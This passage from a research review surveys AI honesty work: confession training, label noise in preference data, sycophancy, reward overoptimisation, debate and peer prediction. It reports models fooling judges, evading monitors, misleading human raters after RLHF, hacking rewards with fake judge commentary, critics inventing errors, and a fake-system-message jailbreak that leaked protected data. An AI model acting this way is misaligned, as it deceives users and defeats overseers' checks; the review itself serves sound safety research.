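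At Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues studied this harder case in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). Three of their five tests used Claude models trained to lie about or conceal something, such as a secret instruction written in code. The other two used an ordinary Claude model under pressure to give false answers. General honesty training on unrelated examples raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

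Wang and colleagues also tried giving models a separate honest personality, but this worked less well than training and prompting the ordinary assistant to be honest. This is a reason to doubt that confessions work because of their separate channel. It isn't conclusive, because their models had learned to lie about the facts in question, whereas OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a stronger model that had no such training. OpenAI could test the channel's effect by requesting the same report as an ordinary follow-up question from the user.

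Researchers have also tried training models to report themselves while they work. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 that learned to call a reporting tool whenever they behaved deceptively.

### Candour outside the report

Confessions don't make the main answer more honest. OpenAI describes them as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it, and in the word-count experiment the model kept fooling the judge as its confessions improved. Similarly, after Li and colleagues trained their model, it completed its secret aims and evaded an automated monitor about as often as before, and became honest only when questioned. A user who never sees the confession gets the same misleading answer. Wang and colleagues' honesty training acts on ordinary answers, so it may help such a user more.

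Training on confessions could still affect the main answer indirectly, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by storing the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main answers, which is a drawback for anyone hoping it would make them more honest too.

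In a confession, the model also answers a fixed set of questions. Barak and colleagues warn that it might answer them honestly but not mention a problem they don't cover. A model's written reasoning can reveal such problems without prompting. In an early comparison using tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Barak and colleagues note that these tests measure influences rather than misconduct and don't suit confessions well.

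Confession training might make models more likely to reveal protected information when a user fakes a system message asking for it. One reader of the post described getting more than 20 models in a jailbreaking competition to leak such information by imitating a system message and having the models fill in a form, with one field for the user's answer and another for whatever they were withholding. Barak and colleagues agreed that a deployed model would have to learn to accept requests only in a genuine system message. They added that a confession needs to mention that the model refused something and why, but generally doesn't need to include the protected information.

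OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computation and data, so they don't show what much longer training would do. Longer training would give the model more practice at finding and explaining its faults, but also more chances to learn which faults the judge misses. Barak and colleagues hope that honesty in confessions can become a reflex that even a very capable model couldn't suppress, like always typing an exclamation mark after the word "apple". They concede that a model aware of this reflex might try to get around it by writing misleading material for itself to read before confessing, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

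## Experiments: training on biased and noisy judgements

A confession reward still depends on a judge, and the rewards for most open-ended answers are ultimately based on human ratings. In theory, raters' random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but their shared errors remain. Researchers can test this by deliberately corrupting labels or by training models on the approval of raters with known weaknesses.

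### Random errors in image labels

The best-known evidence that errors cancel comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran the digit-reading experiments that the hopeful character in Davis's play relies on. They added randomly labelled examples to a fixed set of correctly labelled images. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still read 91% of handwritten digits correctly, although only about 11% of its training labels were right, compared with the 10% expected by chance. With 10 random labels for every correct one, another network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 85% accuracy.

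A network can learn from mostly random labels because their effects roughly cancel out while the correct labels all push it the same way, but this takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a 23-fold increase for five times as many random labels per correct one. Once the network had enough labels, adding more barely improved it.

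Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that was skewed toward one wrong digit. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they made that digit increasingly common among the noisy labels. Accuracy hardly changed until it was almost as common as the correct digit. The wrong digit never became more common than the correct one, so the experiment doesn't cover mistakes that most raters make. The noise could also depend on which digit an image showed but not on the particular image, whereas people's misconceptions are about particular questions.

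### Random errors in preference data

A comparison has only two possible labels, so the correct one stays more common as long as raters get fewer than half of comparisons wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites error rates of 19–37% for crowd workers on one benchmark and 21–37% for reward models on several others.

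To measure how such errors affect training, the researchers treated the answer a large reward model preferred in each pair as the better one, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices. They used the resulting data to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and hold conversations. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The researchers then counted how often the model's answers beat those it had given before this training.

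Ten more points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it did worse than before training. One plausible reason the win rate fell faster at high noise is that each wrong label cancels a right one. After this cancellation, 40% of the labels still train the model in the right direction at 30% noise, but only 10% do at 45%.

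Gao and colleagues tested three patterns of noise: mistakes at a flat rate, mistakes mostly on close calls, and choices by a grader whose score for each answer included a random error. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. Gupta and Joshi, in their survey of program and model graders, concluded nearly the reverse, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The two findings are compatible, because Gao and colleagues tested only random errors, which didn't consistently favour one kind of answer.

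A stronger KL penalty didn't protect the model from the noise and sometimes made the results worse. This is unsurprising, since the penalty also limits what the model learns from correct labels.

Later experiments show similar losses. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered a DPO model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

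*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models in the same way. A language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the language model's default answer. A win rate of 50% means the reward model's picks were no better than the default answers. The table gives win rates, in per cent, for an ordinary reward model and one trained with a correction for noise.

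| Model and task | Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | Ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| | Corrected | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| | Corrected | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| | Corrected | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Ordinary | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
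| | Corrected | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

The flips came on top of any errors already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong. By that standard, most of these reward models held up well, though the ordinary one for Qwen's dialogue chose answers worse than the default.

The correction changes how the reward model treats labels it disagrees with. Let Δ be the score of the answer the rater preferred minus the score of the other one. Ordinary training minimises −log[e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1)], which pushes hardest on the comparisons where the reward model most strongly disagrees with the rater. Many of those are simply mislabelled. The corrected version minimises

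−log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η),

where η is the assumed share of wrong labels. When Δ is very negative, this expression is almost flat, so the reward model stops trying to fit the comparison. Nobody knows η in practice, and Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune. For noisy program graders, Cai and colleagues instead use an appeals mechanism to estimate during training how often the grader rejects right answers.

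The derivation assumes that raters are wrong less than half of the time on every pair. If 70% of raters prefer a popular falsehood, an ordinary reward model learns to prefer it with 70% probability. A corrected model that assumes a noise rate of at least 30% treats the minority's correct judgements as noise and learns to prefer the falsehood with nearly 100% probability. The correction strengthens the majority's preference, which helps when errors are random but would make a shared misconception worse.

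### Random errors in rewards for code

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports results from multiple runs of reinforcement learning on short Python problems. For each problem, the researchers inverted the test results of all the sampled answers with a chosen probability. With up to 20% noise, Qwen3 8B's average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with accurate tests. At 30% it was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty intervals are wider than these differences. At 20% noise, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

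Inverting every result in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise for GRPO because it exactly reverses the update. At 30% noise, seven updates in ten go the right way and three go the opposite way, a net four in ten in the right direction. Inverting the results of single answers changes which answers in a group look better than the others. At 10% noise, that lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while inverting whole groups lowered it to 89.1.

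The damage also varies between models and training set-ups. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, though part of the loss may come from the study's choice of algorithm. They also report that false acceptances did more harm than false rejections in the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, even though the grader was equally informative in both cases (J = 0.3). With no errors, it scored 20.8.

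*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* redrew the noise each time a problem came up again, so an answer that got a wrong grade once would probably get the right one later. A rater with a misconception gives the same wrong grade every time, and the paper states that its controlled experiments don't model such persistent blind spots.

### Raters who prefer agreeable falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a consistent bias in real preference data. They took thousands of Anthropic's comparisons, used a language model to describe how the two answers in each differed, and checked which differences predicted the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's stated views was one of the strongest predictors.

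"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and the reward model scored several replies. 95% of the time, it gave a higher score to a reply that agreed with the user than to one that only corrected the user. When the correction came with a helpful explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher about 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

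The 95% figure is for bare corrections. A reply that only says "that's wrong" is unhelpful as well as disagreeable, so some of the preference against it may have nothing to do with flattery. The 45% figure, for explained corrections, is better evidence of a systematic error, because the reward model often rejected a good correction.

The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 often had the same preference.

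### Training a model to win approval

Sharma and colleagues show that the answers people approve of in the data are not always true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied RLHF to models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right.

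After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and by 18.3 points for the programs. The model trained on the passages learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people tried.

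The raters made more mistakes because training had made the answers more persuasive. Hiring more raters wouldn't have helped much, since each would have had the same few minutes to check the same answers, but giving them more time per answer might have helped. The result also doesn't show whether the models internally represented their answers as false, since a model can become more persuasive without doing so.

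In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) at Stanford trained models on the preferences of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 audience members, simulated by GPT-4o mini with different personal profiles, each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought about each version.

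The audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't check them against the product descriptions. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the description never mentions silicone. All 20 audience members lacked the same information, so a majority vote couldn't correct for it.

GPT-4o, which had the source material, checked about 1,000 new messages per task for false claims. The table shows the results for the variant that predicts the audience's thoughts, along with its win rates against the untrained model.

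| Task and model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

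False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where about three more posts in every hundred contained a false claim. In sales, the increase for Qwen was about four more pitches in every thousand. One fairly minor example of disinformation was a post that gave a bomb attack's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

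Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehood. In another variant, Qwen's sales pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent the product, but their win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point, so it is doubtful that the audience was rewarding the false claims. Fine-tuning a model on its own pitches might make it embellish more regardless of which pitches win. Training a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from the audience.

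El and Zou checked whether the gains carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that an audience that can't check facts gives a model little incentive to be accurate. It is weaker evidence about how fast honesty declines when a model is trained on such an audience's judgements.

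### Students that know more than their supervisors

All these raters made errors that their models might have been able to avoid. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training to study whether a capable model learns its supervisor's mistakes or avoids them. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels.

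"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured success by how much of the gap the student closed. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct labels, a student that reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels has closed half of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 closed about half of the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2. The student already understood the tasks well, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do.

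Results were much worse for reward models, which matter most here. Students trained on a weak model's predictions of human preferences typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Students also picked up their supervisors' errors. In some runs, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the student learned to reproduce the weak labels. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where it disagreed with the supervisor, brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that these results may overstate how well the method works. A large model may find a small model's mistakes hard to imitate, but a future model that has read vast amounts of human writing may find human mistakes easy to imitate. Their experiments therefore don't settle the earlier concern about the human simulator.

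More recent work uses weak supervisors in reinforcement learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that had to predict which tests each answer would pass. Qwen3 8B scored 48.7 before training and 90.0 after training with accurate tests. With a 30-billion-parameter grader it reached 87.1, or 93% of the improvement from accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, half its own size, it reached 70.4, or 53%. Each grader had only one run, and the two differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the number.

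A weak grader can also become worse as its student improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a grader without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Labels from such a grader are least reliable where a strong student has the most to learn, and collecting more of them would not change that.

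### True quality under heavy optimisation

Even a reward model trained on error-free comparisons makes mistakes, and optimising answers against it exploits them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

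Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When they sampled n answers and kept the best-scoring one, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β ln d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. As an illustration of the first formula, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 brings d to 3, and the gain drops to 0.75. The extra 21,850 answers have made the result worse.

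In this set-up, more labels did help. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher peak gold scores, as did larger ones, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. This makes sense because the gold model was right by definition, so every error came from the smaller model's imperfect learning. Any mistakes shared by real raters would be part of the gold score, so the experiment couldn't have detected them. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it acted much like stopping training early.

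Later experiments have replaced the gold reward model with known correct answers. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the scores from a fine-tuned language-model judge and an accurate grader agreed until about step 450 of training, then began to diverge. In the same experiment, the model being trained did not exploit a grader that output only a score, without writing out its reasoning. Another study rewarded whole answers using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

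These models often learn which wording earns reward. In a third study from the survey, a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when its solutions were rephrased. Results also depend on chance. Of ten otherwise identical runs against a judge that only accepted or rejected answers, five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted, so a developer who had tried the judge only once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

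### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

A developer who can tell which comparisons reflect a bias can give them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that lead people into well-known reasoning errors. In the most famous question, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible.

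Reward models usually assume that every rater is equally reliable. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this amounts to multiplying the difference between two answers' scores by a fixed number, which researchers call the rationality parameter. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each comparison, at

1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where D is a language model's estimate of how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k are tuned on validation data. A comparison that looks sound gets a weight near 1, and one that looks biased gets a weight near 0. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one, weights of 0.2 and 0.9 turn a 3-to-1 defeat into a narrow win, 0.9 to 0.6.

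They simulated the raters by fixing how often the biased answer won. The next table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after GRPO training with the resulting reward model. Before this training, it answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Ordinary reward model | With adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
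| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column is the clearest experimental evidence on shared errors. When biased and correct labels were equally common, the model did about as well as before. When 75% of the labels were biased and the rest were correct, it lost nearly every correct answer. Rolnick and colleagues' networks could learn even when 89% of the labels were wrong because those errors varied, whereas the errors here all followed the same bias.

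How well the adjustment works depends on how well the judge spots the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues hope that even a weak judge would be useful, citing Burns and colleagues in support, but their own results suggest otherwise for biases the judge can't detect. The developers also needed 20 checked examples of each kind of bias to correct cases where the judge gave the opposite of the right answer.

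The method works by adding information that the raters didn't provide. That is reasonable for textbook fallacies, because any language model's training data describes them. But a judge trained on human writing may help much less with a misconception that most of that writing repeats.

### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, have long had to deal with examiners who mark too harshly. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a psychometric method for this problem to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including several language models. Fifteen people had rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

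The method, a many-facet Rasch model, treats each rating as the result of several influences. The log-odds of a rater giving a summary one score instead of the next lower one equal

quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score.

If raters rate enough of the same items, the model can estimate each part separately. Its estimates showed that three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept mostly to the middle of the scale.

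T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters had done most of the marking for one of those two models. But nobody has an independent measure of the summaries' quality, so we can't tell whether the new ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept, and they did not train a model on the adjusted scores.

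This kind of error matters less for ordinary RLHF than for scores on a scale, because a rater who compares two answers is harsh on both, and the effect largely cancels out. The method also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so if all 15 gave a summary that repeated a popular falsehood high marks for accuracy, the model would rate the summary as accurate.

### Filtering out unreliable comparisons

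Another approach is to find the bad labels and remove them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked Anthropic's widely used preference data against eight highly ranked public reward models. On 7.1% of comparisons, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did.

Three new annotators then examined a sample. In 64% of the cases where all eight reward models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, the label was a plain mistake. In one comparison, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggests asking the dog over one that recommends a bed and toys.

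Other problems arose because raters had to choose one answer even when both were bad. When the annotators judged both answers bad, the reason in 36% of pairs was that both were false or irrelevant. A rater who must choose between two falsehoods records a preference for one of them, and the reward model is trained on that preference as if it were approval. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "both are bad" and leaving those pairs out of training.

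Their cleaning method reverses a label when all eight reward models reject it. In the safety half of the data, it also removes pairs when only one to three of the models agree with the label. It keeps the rest, including comparisons where people's tastes differ. With GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama-3 8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the original data. Gao, Alon and Metzler also found that filtering by confidence helped, but only for certain types of noise.

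This kind of filtering is well suited to careless errors, which the reward models are unlikely to share, but it could make sycophancy worse. If most of the eight reward models favour answers that agree with the user, they will flag the raters who preferred a correction, and cleaning the data will remove or reverse some of its most honest labels. GPT-4o's evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem if GPT-4o also favours agreement.

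### More raters or more questions

A developer with a fixed budget can ask several people to rate each item, or ask one person per item and cover many more items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated this choice with real ratings of toxicity, safety and similar qualities. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably each design showed which of two models was better.

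The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. Adding items helped more than adding raters when measuring how often a model matched the majority's answer. Capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item, often more than ten rather than the usual one to five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right split, but even a larger number could give unreliable conclusions if split badly.

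Their work concerns benchmarks, but it fits what the training experiments suggest. Rolnick and colleagues' networks learned the right categories from one unreliable label per example because there were many labeled examples. A developer who only needs the model to prefer the right answer can therefore often use few raters per question. A developer who also wants well-calibrated confidence has more reason to ask several people the same question, because a single label doesn't show how much people disagree.

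Few of these studies varied the number of labels while holding everything else fixed, so the middle column of this table is incomplete.

| Type of error | Did more labels help? | What did help |
|---|---|---|
| Random image labels, with the correct label still the most common | Yes, until the network had enough | Larger networks and larger batches |
| Random flips in comparisons | Not tested directly | Training that ignores labels the model strongly disagrees with; filtering, for some types of noise |
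| A bias shared by most raters | No; accuracy stayed at 1.8% as the biased labels per question rose from three to five | Giving less weight to comparisons that a separate judge recognises as biased |
| Raters who can't check the facts | A majority vote of 20 did not prevent false claims | No remedy tested |
| A weak supervisor's mistakes | Not tested directly | Rewarding the student's own confidence; a stronger grader |
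| A reward model's own mistakes under heavy optimisation | Yes, true quality peaked higher | A larger reward model; stopping early |
| Harsh or lenient individual raters | Not tested directly | Estimating each rater's severity changed the ranking, with no proof that it became more accurate |
| Careless labels and pairs with no good answer | Not tested directly | Reversing or removing labels that several reward models reject |

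## Experiments: honesty signals that do not rest on one rater's verdict

Adding graders of the same kind does little to correct the mistakes they share. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Researchers have therefore turned to three sources of information that the judges lack: an opponent's arguments against the answer, other models' answers to the same question, and the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer.

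### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose a model backs a false answer with a 100-step argument that contains one wrong step. A judge who has time to check only one step, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of finding it. If an opponent has read the whole argument and points to the wrong step, the judge needs to check only that one. One exposed flaw is enough to defeat the argument, so a model that expects such an opponent does best by arguing for the true answer. This reasoning fails if the opponent can't find the flaw, if the judge doesn't recognise it, or if the judge also accepts objections to sound steps.

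*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success for debate. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Results were mixed when the debaters didn't have that advantage, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The researchers read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

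Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on code and logic problems, a critic improved the reward labels only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. The judges may therefore have gained more from learning the opinion of a better-informed critic than from weighing the arguments.

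### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as a training reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the answer and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes accepted it, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

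In a comparison run without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

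Training did not make the critic honest. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning, the critic invented quotations and errors, yet the solver's accuracy still improved. Debate can therefore make answers more truthful while training the same network to argue dishonestly in another role. Kenton and colleagues leave debate's effect on deception to future work.

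They also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. They believe players trained through debate will usually exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, though a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that also raised accuracy, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

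In another of their tests, the critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it on correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This bears directly on the premise of debate, because knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge of it.

Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit, but they measured verdicts on finished answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues measured what a model learned from a judge's verdicts over a training run.

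### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A critic can supply a missing fact, but the judge may already believe the opposite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which of two statements about unfamiliar science and technology was correct, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

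Debate appears to have helped, but people started at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would have scored. Anyone who merely lost confidence in a false belief and guessed would have contributed to the rise. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by confidence, gave a larger improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, so debate tended to strengthen whichever belief the model started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved despite the false belief, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

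Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. When seven judges based on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate after the same kind of discussion. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one, while in the mixed panels they were less likely to.

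Debate does not remove people's shared biases either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people and found that arguments designed to appeal to such biases moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side making them, whether or not that side was right.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a form of debate that accounts for these errors. A debate breaks a large question into small ones, some of which a person has to answer. Irving assumes that people get at most a small share ε of these questions wrong, but that nobody knows which ones.

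One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as untrustworthy. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. With ideal players, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

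Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's whole case rests on people's answers to three questions that make up far less than 1% of the total. Bob can reject all three and win, even if people answered them correctly. Alice therefore needs support from more questions than Bob can reject. A reader of the post worried that most true claims would fail this test, because only a tiny fraction of the questions people could answer are relevant to any one claim.

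The share ε also depends on which questions a developer counts. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer their arguments into that 1%, where every human answer is wrong. Irving's post presents this as an open problem and reports no experiment. A developer can record which questions the debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly. A commenter suggests estimating ε by having expert teams spend longer on a sample of questions, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The commenter acknowledges that the second method would set ε by usefulness, not safety.

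### Paying answers for predicting other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a third party, called the expert, predict what someone else will answer, so it needs no verdict from a judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Suppose models A and B each read a long contract and say whether the tenant may leave early. The expert, a small model that couldn't work this out itself, first gives B a 50% chance of answering "yes". It then reads A's answer and changes its estimate to 80% if A wrote "yes" and 20% if A wrote "no". A's score is

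ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before).

If A believes the answer is "yes" and these estimates are accurate, B will answer "yes" 80% of the time. An honest "yes" from A then scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when B agrees and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, when B disagrees. A averages 0.19 by answering honestly and −0.64 by lying and writing "no", and the scoring doesn't require anyone to know what the contract actually allows.

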